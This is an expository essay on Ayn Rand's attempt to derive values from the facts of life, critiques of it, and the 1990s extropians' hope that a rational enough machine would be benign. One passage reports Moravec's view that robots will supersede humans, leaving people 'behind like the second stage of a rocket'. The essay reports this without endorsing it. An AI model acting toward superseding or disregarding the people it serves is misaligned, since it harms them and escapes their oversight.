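# Objectivist Ethics Among the Extropians: Deriving Values from Life and Expecting Rational Minds to Be Benign

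## Ayn Rand, the extropians and the gap between facts and values

Objectivist ethics is the moral theory of Ayn Rand (1905–1982), a Russian-born American novelist and philosopher. Rand held that things can be good or bad only for beings that can die, and that the facts about what keeps such a being alive therefore determine what it ought to do. In the 1990s she had readers among the extropians, a loose, mostly American group of technological optimists who hoped to live indefinitely, become more intelligent and free themselves from government control. The extropians also often discussed machines that might outthink people. A few people in or near the group came to expect that such a machine, if rational enough, would work out the correct values for itself and pose no danger to anyone.

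Rand's argument is one route to that expectation. Other routes exist, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what she actually claimed.

### Rand and Objectivism

Rand grew up in St Petersburg as Alissa Rosenbaum, saw the Russian Revolution at first hand, and left the Soviet Union in the mid-1920s, intending never to return. She read and wrote scripts in Hollywood before *The Fountainhead* (1943) made her famous. By 1958 she had enough followers to start an organised movement with the psychologist Nathaniel Branden, which had its own journals and lecture courses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010), only a few professional philosophers have taken her work seriously, partly because she seldom defended her views against objections and often dismissed other philosophers after a cursory reading. Their neglect doesn't settle whether her argument works.

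Rand set out her ethics mainly in two texts. In the novel *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), the scientists, inventors and industrialists of America go on strike, and their leader, John Galt, explains why in a long speech. The philosopher Gregory Salmieri, in *“Man’s Life” as the Standard of Value*, sees the novel as the first exposition of her mature moral philosophy, which starts from the claim that there is a morality of reason and that "Man's Life is its standard of value". Four years later, Rand (1961) made the case again in *The Objectivist Ethics*, a paper for a symposium at the University of Wisconsin. She opened by quoting Galt and quoted him again at the main steps of the argument, so the paper is closer to a commentary on the speech than to a new argument. Rand (1964) then included it in a collection of essays whose title, *The Virtue of Selfishness*, roughly states her conclusion.

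Objectivism, Ayn Rand's name for her philosophy, holds that the world is what it is regardless of anyone's wishes, that reason is the only way to know it, and that each person's own happiness is the proper aim of their life. In politics it favours pure capitalism, with a state that only protects individual rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her short summary, which describes man as "a heroic being" whose moral purpose is his own happiness and whose "only absolute" is reason.

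The name "Objectivist" comes from a distinction that Rand thought other philosophers had missed. She believed they argued over whether values are intrinsic (present in things whether or not anyone is around) or subjective (a matter of what somebody happens to like). Her term "objective" names a third possibility, in which value depends on how a living thing and its surroundings fit together. For example, though the example isn't Rand's, vitamin C is good *for people* because of how human bodies work, not in itself or because people enjoy it, and a person can be wrong about that.

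Rand's Objectivism is easily confused with objective morality, which in the ordinary philosophical sense means moral truths that hold whatever anyone believes or wants. Objectivism is one particular theory of what those truths are and where they come from. A Catholic or a utilitarian can believe in objective morality, and both would reject most of what Rand taught. Someone who wrote on an internet forum in 1996 that morality is objective may have had Rand in mind, or may never have read her.

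Her theory is also a form of egoism, the view that each person ought to pursue his or her own interest. This differs from the claim that everybody is already selfish, which Rand plainly did not believe, since she thought people had acted as their own destroyers through most of history. She recommended rational egoism, the pursuit of one's own long-term interest as reason identifies it. The requirement to be rational excludes the sadist, whose pleasures Rand counted as steps toward his own destruction, and the robber, who in her view gains something for the moment and suffers for it later. The person she admired lives for his own sake, "neither sacrificing himself to others nor sacrificing others to himself", and the second half of that phrase tends to surprise critics of egoism, who expect only the first.

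### From "is" to "ought"

Suppose that the milk in the fridge has gone bad, and that a child who drinks it will be sick. These are statements about what is the case. The conclusion that nobody ought to give the child the milk follows only with a further, unspoken premise, that one ought not to make children sick. No additional facts about the milk or the child's digestion will supply that premise. Somebody who hated the child could accept all the facts and still give the child the milk.

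David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, raised the problem of the is-ought gap, which is that statements of fact alone do not seem to entail statements about what one ought to do. People rarely notice the gap when cooking, because nearly everyone in a kitchen already accepts the missing value premise. The gap matters when people disagree about that premise, or when a mind is so unfamiliar that nobody can assume it accepts the premise.

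An easy way to get from facts to instructions is to make the instructions conditional. "If you want the child to stay well, don't give her the milk" follows from the facts because it only states what leads to what. But it gives no instruction to someone who doesn't want the child to stay well, and it leaves open whether anyone ought to want that.

Rand thought she could derive values from facts: "The fact that a living entity is, determines what it ought to do." Her followers widely credit her with solving the problem, but others suspect that she only moved the "if" elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her morality is conditional because it binds those who choose to live, and she recognised no duty to make that choice. On that reading, much depends on what sort of choice it is and on what can be said to a being that doesn't make it.

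If the facts alone settle what a being ought to do, then learning more facts can improve its ethical judgement, and a machine with a superhuman grasp of the facts should be a superhumanly good judge of right and wrong, though whether it would act on that judgement is a separate question. If the facts don't settle it, a machine could know everything about the milk and the child and still not care whether the child drinks the milk.

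### The extropians

The word "extropy" means the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Extropians want to increase extropy, though the term is a metaphor and nobody has a way to measure it.

Max More, born Max O'Connor, was a British student of philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford when he became the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor for cryonic suspension, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and changed his surname to remind himself to keep improving. There he and another graduate student, Tom Bell, who wrote as T.O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy*. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000),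 a sympathetic but worried portrait by an AI researcher who knew several of the people involved, dates the first issue to August/September 1988 and puts its print run at 50 copies. The e-mail list followed in 1991. More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute in 1992 and held its first conference in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, by the sociologist James Hughes (2002), the keynote speaker was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who spoke on how robots would inevitably supersede human beings.

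The movement happened mostly in writing. Hughes observed that most people who considered themselves extropians had never met another one and took part only through the list, which had drawn thousands of subscribers over a decade. The magazine seems to have brought these people together more than it converted them. Forste recalled in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* (Krieger, Forste and colleagues) that many readers found views in the magazine they already held but had no name for.

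More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, a notice for people who had asked about the group, challenged the assumption that death, centralised and coercive government, and fixed limits to human ability are inevitable. So extropians discussed anti-ageing treatments and cryonics, smart drugs and links between brains and computers, private money and experimental communities. They did not all agree on how little government would be enough. Goertzel judged that the vast majority were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish the state entirely or nearly so, which would put many of them beyond Rand, who wanted a small state. Hughes reports poll figures from early 2002 that suggest a smaller majority, with 56% of respondents on the list calling themselves libertarian or anarchist. The poll came late and covered only those who chose to answer, but it does suggest a strong libertarian tendency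 with a sizeable minority outside it.

Max More named *Atlas Shrugged* among the first ten books on his recommended reading list, though he warned that listing a book did not imply full agreement with it or its author. The listing shows that extropians thought Rand worth reading, but it shows little about which of her conclusions any of them accepted.

Most extropians saw artificial intelligence as one interest among several, but some put it first. Goertzel singled out Eliezer Yudkowsky, then one of the younger members, who thought the best plan was to build a computer smarter than people and let it solve the remaining problems. Yudkowsky proposed a "seed AI", a moderately intelligent program that could repeatedly rewrite its own code to make itself smarter. Anyone with such a plan needs some view of what goals the resulting machine would have.

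### From Rand to a benign machine

A reader of Rand had the materials for an answer close at hand. Spelled out, the reasoning has five links:

1. Values arise from life. Things can be good or bad only for a being that faces the alternative of living or dying.
2. One's own life is the standard of value, the measure by which a living being's other goals count as good or bad.
3. Reason is the human means of living. A plant draws its food from the soil and an animal hunts by its senses, but people have to think in order to farm, build and heal.
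4. Rational interests do not conflict. People who understand their own good have nothing to gain from preying on one another.
5. So a more rational mind, a machine included, would be right and benign. It would see the correct values more clearly than people do, and those values would give it no reason to harm them.

The first four are Rand's, and all of them appear in the 1961 paper, with some qualifications. Rand made "man's life" in general the abstract standard for everyone, and made each individual's own life the purpose for which he uses that standard. She also limited the harmony of interests to people who do not desire what they haven't earned and who deal with one another as traders, so her claim hardly covers two parties who have no need to trade.

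The fifth link is not Rand's. "The Objectivist Ethics" mentions machines only to make points about living things. She likened human emotions to an electronic computer that the mind has to program. She also asked her audience to imagine a robot that moves and acts but that nothing can damage or change, and concluded that it could have no values. If that example bears on the fifth link at all, it seems to count against it, because a machine with no values would not have the correct ones. When she wrote about reason, she meant the reason of a human being, who has to choose to think and who will die if the thinking goes badly enough. Whoever extended her argument to a different kind of mind needed a reason to think it would still hold.

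Few people held all five links in the argument. The extropians' own statement of principles fits awkwardly with its conclusion that every sufficiently rational mind will agree on ethics. That conclusion needs something universal, and More wrote in the 1998 version of the statement that he was not presenting the principles as "absolute truths or universal values". Goertzel went further and described the extropians as people who had recognised that morals are relative to biology and culture. He was generalising about a group whose members disagreed with one another, so his remark can't settle what any one of them thought, but it suggests that they were not, as a group, orthodox Objectivists.

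Not all the extropians were confident that intelligent machines would be benign. Goertzel quotes a 1993 exchange in which the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec about the social effects of the robots he foresaw. Moravec replied that these hardly mattered, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate. He may have been, but he did not promise that the superior minds would look after the inferior ones. More imagined the improved human being as someone who would "exude benevolence", which is closer to the hope that rational minds will be benign, though he was describing a person and not a computer.

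Someone can also accept the fifth link and none of the others. Anyone who believes in objective morality of any kind, and thinks that intelligence is what it takes to discover it, can expect a very intelligent machine to be good without considering amoebas, trade or the choice to live. So a hopeful post about machine ethics isn't enough by itself to show that its author was following Rand. Nor can we infer from someone's having read *Atlas Shrugged* closely that they had any opinion about machines.

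## How Rand derives values from the facts of life

In her 1961 lecture, Rand asked why anyone needs a code of values before asking what people ought to do. She complained that philosophers had taken the existence of ethics for granted and argued only over whether it should be based on the wishes of God, society or the individual. If some fact about human beings makes a code of values necessary, that fact might also determine which code is right.

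Rand took years to find a basis for morality that satisfied her. Wright (2023), in *Ayn Rand's Ethics*, examines her notes for a non-fiction book that she worked on between 1943 and 1945 and never finished. In them she based morality on an axiom, "Man exists and must survive as man." Wright finds three claims in it: people exist, they should seek to survive, and if they seek to survive they should act in accordance with their nature. The second claim is already an "ought", and nothing supports it. Rand imagined someone asking why he had to regard his own survival as desirable. She replied that he didn't have to, but that he should then admit it and "get out of the way". That reply is an odd one to make about an axiom, which for her was a truth that people rely on even when they try to deny it. Wright takes it as a sign that she was already thinking of a decision more than of a truth. By the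 time she wrote Galt's speech, she had replaced the axiom with an analysis of what a value is.

### The argument in steps

Rand did not number her premises, and she moved quickly between claims of different kinds. Some are conceptual, meaning that they concern what a value is and what has to be true before anyone can speak of one. Others are biological, in the loose sense that they describe how living things stay alive. The normative ones call something good or tell somebody what to do. In order, her steps are roughly these:

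1. A value is something that a being acts to gain or keep. *Conceptual.*
2. Nothing can be a value unless it is a value to somebody, and unless that somebody faces an alternative that action can affect. *Conceptual.*
3. The basic alternative is existence or nonexistence, and only living things face it. *Biological, though the word "basic" adds a conceptual claim.*
4. So the concept of value depends on the concept of life, and things can be good or bad only for something alive. *Conceptual.*
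5. Goals that serve as means need a final goal that is not a means to anything further. *Conceptual.*
6. Life is the only thing that is an end in itself. *Partly biological and partly normative.*
7. So each organism's own life is its ultimate value and its standard of value, and what the organism is determines what it ought to do. *Normative.*
8. Human beings do not know automatically how to stay alive. They have to reason, and they can choose not to. *Biological, with a claim about free will.*
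9. So a person who chooses to live ought to live as a rational being, and rationality is the chief virtue. *Normative.*

Steps 1 to 4 form one line of argument, steps 5 and 6 form another, and the two meet in step 7. Objectivists may object to labeling the steps as either normative or factual. The Objective Standard (2002), an Objectivist journal, describes values in a chapter for beginners as facts about what a living thing needs. On that view, step 7 is both normative and factual, and the whole purpose of the argument is to show this.

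An invented example illustrates the steps. Nora is nineteen and wondering whether to learn a trade, and she has electrical work in mind.

Under the first step, the training becomes a value to Nora when she fills in the application for an apprenticeship, because she is then acting to get it. Her vague admiration for electricians is not enough. The definition is broad enough that The Objective Standard's own examples include the churchgoer who values sermons and the heroin user who values the high. At this stage, "value" means only what someone pursues, whether or not it is good for them.

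Rand's second step comes from asking "of value to whom and for what?" The "whom" is Nora, and the "for what" requires an alternative, meaning that she could succeed or fail depending on what she does. If Nora were going to wake up tomorrow as a qualified electrician no matter what she did today, she would have nothing to act for.

Rand's third step is to trace every such alternative, including whether Nora qualifies, back to the alternative of life or death. An iron bar doesn't have to do anything to keep existing, and even if it rusts, its matter goes on existing in another form. A tree has to keep drawing up water. If it stops, it dies, though its chemicals remain. The Objective Standard argues that pairs such as food and poison, or knowledge and ignorance, matter only because there are living beings for whom one of the two is better. On this account, Nora's skill or lack of it matters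 because she has to eat and can die.

The fourth step is a claim about the origin of the concept of value. Rand called this concept "genetically dependent" on the concept of life, meaning that people can form the idea of a value only by noticing things that have something to lose. Wright thinks her argument lacked this step in the 1940s. She already believed that plants and animals pursue values, but anyone who preferred a narrower use of the word could have accused her of changing the subject. She needed to show that the facts justify grouping a root's search for water with a person's search for work.

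This also explains why she thought that speaking of value apart from life was worse than a contradiction in terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rand used the term "stolen concept" for the mistake of using an idea while denying something it depends on. In her view, the sceptical suggestion that all experience might be a dream makes this mistake, because nobody could have the idea of dreaming without contrasting it with being awake. She seems to have thought that speaking of value without a living valuer involves the same error.

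### The indestructible robot

To illustrate her claim that value depends on life, Rand asked her audience to imagine an immortal, indestructible robot that moves and acts but cannot be affected by anything. She concluded that such a robot could have no values, because it would have nothing to gain or lose. It could not regard anything as being for or against it, and it would have no welfare, interests or goals.

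The website Check Your Premises argues that there is no way to tell an action's goal from its side effects without referring to a life that the action benefits. Its example is a robot built to gather stones, whose trips produce a pile of stones and also wear a path in the grass. An onlooker would probably say the robot is trying to do something, but it needs neither the pile nor the path, so on this argument there is no basis for calling one the goal and the other a side effect. For a squirrel gathering nuts, the nuts are the goal because the squirrel will need them in winter, while the path it wears does nothing for it.

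Rand's robot still acts, but nothing is at stake for it. If her audience agreed that it therefore has no values, they had granted step 2, that activity alone does not create values and that values require an alternative that makes a difference to the one acting. Together with the further claim that only living things face the basic alternative, step 2 leads to step 4.

The Atlas Society's *Immortality and Value* treats Rand's robot as a counterfactual meant to clarify what being alive involves, and does not treat an immortal being as a real possibility. Rand was not predicting that anyone would build such a robot, and the example does not depend on its being made of metal. She stipulated that nothing could change the robot at all, which is a stronger condition than immortality, since a person who could not die might still go blind or lose a friend. Her critics have pointed out that machines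 that wear out and break are a different case.

If Nora were turned into this robot, she would have no reason to learn a trade. She would need no wages, a live wire could not hurt her, and passing or failing her exams would not change her.

### Why the chain of ends stops at life

The second line of argument starts from means and ends. A friend asks Nora why she wants the apprenticeship, and she says it leads to a licence. She wants the licence for the paid work, the work for the money, and the money for food and rent. The friend can ask "why?" after each answer, but Rand held that the series must end somewhere. If every goal were only a means, the means would serve nothing, and there would be no goals at all. Aristotle, the one philosopher to whom she acknowledged a large debt, had also looked for a chief good that people want for its own sake.

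The only final end Rand accepted was life, which she described as "a value gained and kept by a constant process of action". One could still ask why Nora wants to be alive. Salmieri has the most helpful account of what Rand had in mind. People cook in order to eat, but they also eat in order to have the energy for things like cooking. Life is the whole set of such activities, each of which helps to keep the others going, rather than a separate goal that they lead to. Nora's wages buy the dinner that gets her to work the next day, so the chain of reasons forms a loop instead of going on forever. Salmieri adds that for Rand no part of a life has intrinsic value, and that the worth of each part depends on its effects and its place in the whole.

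In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, Rand argues that any ultimate end other than one's own life, such as the glory of God or the greatest happiness of everyone, would lead to death if a person followed it consistently. The Objective Standard makes the same point about self-sacrifice. People can occasionally act against their own lives, but someone who did so on principle would not live long, so altruists have to violate their own morality to stay alive.

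Rand addressed Hume's is-ought problem in one short paragraph. She argued that because living things exist and function, values are necessary, and so is an ultimate value, which for each living thing is its own life. She concluded that value judgements must be based on facts, and that what a living thing is determines what it ought to do. She then wrote "So much for the issue" and moved on to pleasure and pain.

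Rand's "ought" applies to plants as well as people. Light is good for a tomato plant and frost is bad for it because of the kind of thing it is, even though it has no wishes and nobody gives it orders. Rand explained in a footnote what she meant by calling bodily functions "goal-directed". She meant only that they result in keeping the organism alive, not that they or nature have conscious purposes. In Rand's view, training as an electrician would be good for Nora in a similar sense. Nora lives by what she can do, so learning to do something useful is good for her even when she doesn't feel like it.

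### The choice to live

Unlike the tomato plant, Nora has a choice. Galt tells his listeners that his morality rests on one axiom, "existence exists", and on one choice, "to live". Wright explains that the axiom is about reality and has no moral content of its own. It means that there is a world and that the things in it have definite natures. Somebody who chooses to live in that world must therefore take the particular steps that its nature and human nature require. The choice plays the role that the claim "survival is desirable" had in the abandoned book.

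On Rand's mature view, words like "should" and "desirable" get their meaning from the goal of sustaining a life. Wright concludes that nobody can sensibly apply them to that goal itself, a consequence that readers of Rand often miss. Strictly speaking, survival is neither desirable nor undesirable, although people can desire it. Rand therefore can't tell Nora that she should live, but she can say that if Nora chooses to live, Nora isn't free to decide what living takes.

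The choice also affects whom moral arguments can reach. In *Atlas Shrugged* the railway executive Dagny Taggart assumes for most of the book that her opponents want to live as she does and will eventually see reason, and she gives up on them only when she decides that they don't want to live. Wright connects this turn in the plot with the change in the theory, since Rand had come to think that moral appeals cannot reach a person who has not made the choice.

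### Plants, animals and people

Rand held that every living thing has values but only human beings need ethics. She explained the difference by comparing how living things find out what is good for them.

A plant takes in water and light automatically, without having to find out what it needs. Some plants grow out from under a rock to reach the sun. Drought or frost may kill a plant, but it cannot act to destroy itself.

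Animals have to move to get food, so they need some form of awareness. The simplest have only sensations, which last as long as the stimulus does. Such an animal continues what feels pleasant and stops what hurts. Rand thought that what the body needs to survive determines what feels pleasant or painful, in people too. She mentioned the rare children born unable to feel pain, who tend not to live long because a small cut can turn into a serious infection before anyone notices it. People also first learn the difference between good and bad through pleasure and pain.

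Higher animals can retain and combine sensations, so they perceive objects and not just stimuli. They can learn, and parents teach their young to hunt or hide. But in Rand's view an animal cannot question what it knows or go beyond it. Her example is an animal that stands paralysed on a railway line in front of a train. It dies because its knowledge does not cover trains. She thought an animal could not decide to ignore a danger.

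People have sensations and perceptions too, but these are not enough to keep them alive. Nora can tell from her hunger that she needs food, but not how to grow it or which berries are poisonous. Rand also denies that people have an instinct for self-preservation. In a passage from Galt's speech that the Ayn Rand Institute reprints, she defines an instinct as an "unerring and automatic form of knowledge", and people can want very much to live without knowing how.

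Human beings can form concepts, which Rand described as grouping many particular things under one idea. A person and a cat can both see a wire, but neither can see that it is live. To know that, the person needs the concept of an electric current, which somebody had to work out from many observations before anybody could teach it. For Rand, reason is the faculty that forms concepts. Salmieri defends her for relying on such claims without consulting biologists. He thinks anyone can grasp from ordinary experience that human beings live by reasoning, just as anyone can grasp that falcons hunt and deer graze.

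Rand's ethics depends on one more difference. In *This Is John Galt Speaking*, the excerpt from the novel published as Rand (1957), Galt points out that the heart and lungs work by themselves and the mind does not. A person can make the effort to think or avoid it, at any time and on any subject. For a human being, Hamlet's "to be or not to be" therefore becomes "to think or not to think". Rand believed that this choice is free in the strong sense that no earlier cause determines it.

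So Rand thought human beings were the only living things that could act to destroy themselves. They need to know what is good for them, but they don't get that knowledge automatically. Ethics is supposed to supply it. An animal that could not go wrong by choice would not need ethics.

### Survival "qua man"

Rand's standard for human beings is what a person needs to survive *qua man* (*qua* is Latin for "as"). She defined this as the survival of a rational being through a whole lifespan, so far as this is open to choice. Staying alive for the short term is not enough, and she explicitly excluded the person who will obey any thug and give up any value to live a little longer.

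Rand considers the whole lifespan because people's earlier decisions affect their later lives. An animal raises its young or stores food for the winter and then begins the cycle again, but a person at fifty still lives with what they did or didn't learn at nineteen.

Rand then named thinking and productive work as the two essentials of the human way of surviving, and contrasted them with two ways of getting by without them. Nora might memorise which coloured wire goes to which terminal and never understand why. In Rand's view, she would then depend on the people who did understand, and also on luck, because she could not tell whom it was safe to copy. Or Nora might steal copper cable and sell it. She would then be living off those who produce things, which Rand thought could succeed only for a while, and much of her case against harming others rests on that claim.

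In Rand's ethics, a trait is immoral if it drains or distracts from the process by which a human being stays alive, even if it does not end that process. Salmieri compares failings such as idleness and dishonesty to dysfunctions in an organism, which can often live for years with something wrong with it. The theory therefore does not predict that every idle or dishonest person will die young.

Rand's writings leave it unclear how much "qua man" adds to plain survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds as many as three accounts of the ultimate goal in them: survival, survival as a rational being, and happiness in the Aristotelian sense of living well. If the goal is survival, Nora should learn a trade because it will help keep her fed and housed over a long life, whereas if the goal is living well, doing skilled work that engages her mind is itself part of achieving it. Rand's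 wording gives some support to both readings, since she described her main values as both the means to one's life and the realization of it.

Rand wrote that happiness can be the purpose of ethics but not its standard. Nora may hope to be happy as an electrician, but she can't decide whether to become one by asking only what would please her. In Rand's view, what pleases a person depends on the values they already hold, and those may be mistaken. Ole Martin Moen builds on this distinction in *Is Life the Ultimate Value*, arguing that life is the ultimate standard for practical reasoning while happiness is the ultimate purpose of valuing anything. He suspects that Rand may have thought so too.

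### Why rationality comes first

Rand's three main values were reason, purpose and self-esteem, and she paired them with the virtues of rationality, productiveness and pride. She defined a virtue as the action by which someone gains or keeps a value. She put rationality first because she saw reason as the basic human means of survival. In her view, people must choose to use reason, and the success of all their other choices depends on that one.

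Rand had not always ranked rationality first. In *The Fountainhead* the primary virtue is independence. Wright traces the change to her view of what can stop people from thinking. In the 1940s she assumed that only other people could stop someone from thinking, by offering the chance to live off their judgement. A castaway on a desert island would think because the alternative was to starve. Later she concluded that a person might refuse to think even there. If so, the choice to think is more fundamental than the choice whether to rely on others, and even a castaway needs a morality.

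For Rand, rationality means accepting reason as one's only source of knowledge and only guide to action. She treated several other virtues as parts of it, including independence, honesty and justice. The basic vice, in her view, is the refusal to know, which she distinguished from ignorance. Nora does nothing wrong by not yet understanding circuits, but she commits this vice if she suspects that a joint she has made is unsafe and puts the thought out of her mind because it is nearly five o'clock.

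Productiveness covers the choice of work. Rand said that any line of rational work would do, "great or modest", and that what counts morally is the fullest use of one's mind. Salmieri compares the standard to the rules of the sonnet, which a poet has to follow but which do not tell him what to write about. So Rand would say that if Nora means to live, she ought to learn some productive work and learn it with understanding. Nursing might serve her as well as electrical work, and to choose between them she has to think about what she wants to make of her life.

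## Whether the argument gets from is to ought

Nora can die, staying alive takes work, and that work takes thought. She could grant Rand all of this, as most of Rand's critics do, but the critics doubt that these facts put Nora under any obligation.

Some Objectivists concede that deduction alone can't provide a foundation for ethics. Harry Binswanger, a philosopher and longtime associate of Rand, agreed with Hume on this in a long 1977 letter to one of her critics, which Check Your Premises later published. He thought Rand's argument also needs a non-deductive step, which people take when they form the concept "value" by observing living things. He regarded this step as a kind of induction, so a critic who merely points out that the conclusion doesn't follow deductively hasn't refuted him.

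He also complained that philosophers reject sound principles because of far-fetched counterexamples. He compared this to a genie who grants a wish to the letter and ruins the wisher. The complaint has some force against the example of an indestructible robot, though Rand introduced that example herself. It is weaker against the examples of nuns, hedonists and salmon because those are real.

### Nozick on needing life and valuing it

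Robert Nozick of Harvard, who became famous in 1974 for defending the minimal state, largely agreed with Rand's politics. But in "On the Randian Argument" (1971) he objected that she had no conclusive deductive proof. He conceded that he might have missed a way to make the argument work, and he expected anyone who knew of one to supply it.

Nozick's main objection is that even if only living things can value anything, it doesn't follow that life is what they should value. To take an example that isn't his, a doctor's skill is worth having only because people fall ill, but that doesn't make illness good.

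A dead person can't pursue any goal, but this shows only that life is valuable as a means. If Nora gave up electrical work to become a nun, she might eat sensibly and see a doctor because she hoped for fifty years of prayer. She would value her life, but for the sake of God. The revised Stanford Encyclopedia entry on Rand, which Check Your Premises quotes, credits Nozick with a secular rival to life as the ultimate end: the greatest happiness of the greatest number. It credits the philosopher Eric Mack with the objection that people might regard survival as a means to a life devoted to God, the common good or the environment.

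The usual Objectivist reply is that any ultimate end other than one's own life would kill a person who pursued it consistently. Binswanger argued more carefully that no one has "spare time" from the task of living. An hour of prayer uses energy that Nora could have spent on something else. If prayer takes more from her life than it contributes, it is bad for her in the way that an unhealthy diet is, even if it never kills her. This may be a fair account of how prayer affects her survival, but it counts against prayer only if survival is already the measure of what is worth doing, since a nun who took prayer as her measure could object in the same way to the time she spends on meals.

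Binswanger applied the same test to people as to the squirrel, whose nuts count as a goal but whose worn path does not. On his view, something is a person's goal only if it benefits their life. Wanting it isn't enough, he argued, because in Rand's theory wants come from earlier value judgements, so appealing to them would be circular. He gave a similar answer to Nozick's question of why the indestructible robot couldn't read *Atlas Shrugged*, find it convincing and start acting for Objectivist values. Binswanger replied that one of the arguments the robot would find convincing is that it can't have any values. He added that the outcome of its actions would make no difference to it, so it would not be acting for the sake of anything.

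Whether or not this test is right for the robot, it seems too strict for people. If Nora finds the chapel locked, she looks for another quiet place to pray, and if she loses her faith, she stops. Her plans don't depend on the wear on her knees. An observer can therefore tell that prayer is the goal and worn knees are a side effect without first working out whether prayer prolongs her life.

Nathaniel Branden, Rand's partner in the Objectivist movement, argued that people like this nun contradict themselves. Anyone who pursues a goal relies on being alive, he claimed, and so implicitly accepts the value of life even while rejecting it as a standard. Moen, in *Is Life the Ultimate Value*, thinks this argument might work against somebody who valued nothing at all. But a hedonist can say that he values his life passionately, since he couldn't enjoy anything without it, and that he values pleasure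 more.

Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen tried a different answer to Nozick in "Nozick on the Randian Argument" (1978). A critic of Rand, in the blog post *The telos of the Randian humanum* (2008), preferred their article to anything he had read by her because it set out the argument in premises and conclusions. In *In Defense of Natural End Ethics* (1983), Den Uyl and Rasmussen called their position a "natural end" interpretation of Rand, based on an idea from Aristotle. Drawing up water and growing leaves are part of a tree's being alive, and they also serve its continued life as the kind of thing it is. If life is in this sense the end of a living thing's activity, then Nozick was wrong to treat it as a mere precondition.

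Rasmussen still held this view decades later. In Cato Unbound's *Neither Stoicist Nor Putnam-Wittgensteinian* (2010), he remarked that the 1978 article already contained much of the philosopher Roderick Long's recent reply to another critic, Michael Huemer. He described the shared approach as a life-based form of natural teleology, which explains what living things do by the ends their activity serves.

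Moen accepts most of this as biology but denies that it amounts to ethics. A person's digestion may well aim at keeping him alive, but what the body prompts isn't automatically right. And if people's deliberate actions always aimed at life, nobody would need an ethical theory prescribing that aim. He objects similarly to an argument by David Kelley, the founder of The Atlas Society, that because existing or not existing is the most fundamental alternative, only an organism's own life can be its ultimate value. Moen quotes Darryl Wright's observation that facing an alternative normally leaves open which option to choose.

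Nozick's objection therefore succeeds against the short form of the argument, in which life is the ultimate value because all values depend on it. The natural-end version can answer him, but it requires ends that give people reasons whether or not they share those ends, and it isn't clear that Rand believed in such ends. In her footnote on "goal-directed" bodily functions, she claimed only that these functions result in the organism's survival.

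### An "ought" for those who choose to live

Rand herself made her morality conditional. In her 1970 essay "Causality Versus Duty", she told of an old woman who, when a man insisted that she had to do something, answered that there was nothing she had to do except die. Rand thought people face many "musts", all conditional. They must eat if they want to survive, and they must work if they want to eat. Binswanger accepted that her ethics therefore contains no categorical imperative, a command that binds people regardless of what they want. He wrote that one cannot say anybody ought to choose to live.

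*Comments on Tara Smith's Viable Values* raises the question of whether rational beings have to do anything. At first glance, they seem not to, since on the Objectivist view they freely choose their own course.

Moen reports that Rasmussen finds this alarming. If obligation depends on a choice that no reason governs, people can opt out of "the moral game" by choosing differently. We don't normally accept "I chose otherwise" as an excuse, because choosing otherwise is what we blame the person for. Wright, who is sympathetic to Rand, raises the case of suicide terrorists obsessed with destroying themselves and innocent people. It is hard to say that they have chosen to live, but it is just as hard to accept that their hatred of life frees them from moral obligations. Moen calls this the problem of subjectivity.

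Several Objectivists accept that morality depends on a choice to live but deny that this leads to the problem. The philosopher Allan Gotthelf agreed with Binswanger that nothing makes the choice necessary, since people have free will and morality begins only once they have chosen. But he thought the word "optional" didn't apply to it. Choosing between vanilla and chocolate is optional because either will serve the purpose of buying ice cream, while the choice to live has no further purpose behind it. He also argued that a person who asks whether to go on living already has an ultimate value, and must answer "yes, of course". He described a real failure to choose life as "simply a shutting down", in which the person isn't weighing anything up.

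Moen replies that this uses "optional" in an unusually narrow sense. People do have a choice about their highest goal, or philosophers wouldn't be arguing over it. He also points out that many defences of the choice to live treat every alternative as a choice of death. Irfan Khawaja, for example, compares the choice to live with the principle of non-contradiction, which a person can abandon only by giving up reasoning. But people can decline to make life their *ultimate* value and still go on living, as Moen notes Kantians and utilitarians seem to do.

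Tara Smith, the philosopher who wrote *Viable Values*, holds that the choice to live "is not subject to rational appraisal". But she also accepts that suicide can be rational in some conditions, and that the choice to live depends on the kind of experience a person finds satisfactory. If pain can make it rational to die, then there do seem to be reasons for or against living, and they come from what life is like for the person living it.

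Leonard Peikoff, Rand's heir, also placed the choice to live before morality in *Objectivism: The Philosophy of Ayn Rand* (1991). But he thought that anyone who threw life away without cause would deserve condemnation as a monster. This is hard to justify if moral judgement applies only to those who have chosen to live. Gotthelf suggested that people may always act against their own lives for some time before shutting down, while morality still applies to them. In that case nobody could leave morality guiltlessly. His answer depends on whether this is psychologically true, and he reserved judgement on that.

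Rasmussen instead denies that obligation rests on the choice to live. On his reading, people choose to live in order to do what they ought to do anyway. He maintained in Cato Unbound (2010) that even "Causality Versus Duty" does not require treating morality as a mere instrument. Gotthelf and Moen think he has misread Rand. Their interpretation better fits her statements that nobody has to live and Wright's account of how she came to use the words "should" and "desirable".

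If the choice comes first, Rand derives the same kind of "ought" as in the milk example, where one shouldn't give the child the milk if one wants her to stay well. Hume's problem doesn't rule out such instructions, and they can be useful because nearly everybody wants to live. But nearly everybody wants other things as well, and Rand's conclusions require people to have chosen life as the goal by which they judge all the rest. No fact in her argument obliges them to make that choice, so the argument doesn't get from "is" to "ought" here.

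### Staying alive or living well

Someone who has chosen life still needs to know what that means, and Objectivists have disagreed about it. Saint-André (1993) describes the two sides in *A Philosophy for Living on Earth*. Kelley, Khawaja and Eyal Mozes took survival as the standard of value, while Den Uyl and Rasmussen preferred flourishing, the usual modern translation of Aristotle's word for a life that goes well. Both sides agreed that people should try to live well, but they disagreed about whether the goodness of such a life depends on its helping them stay alive.

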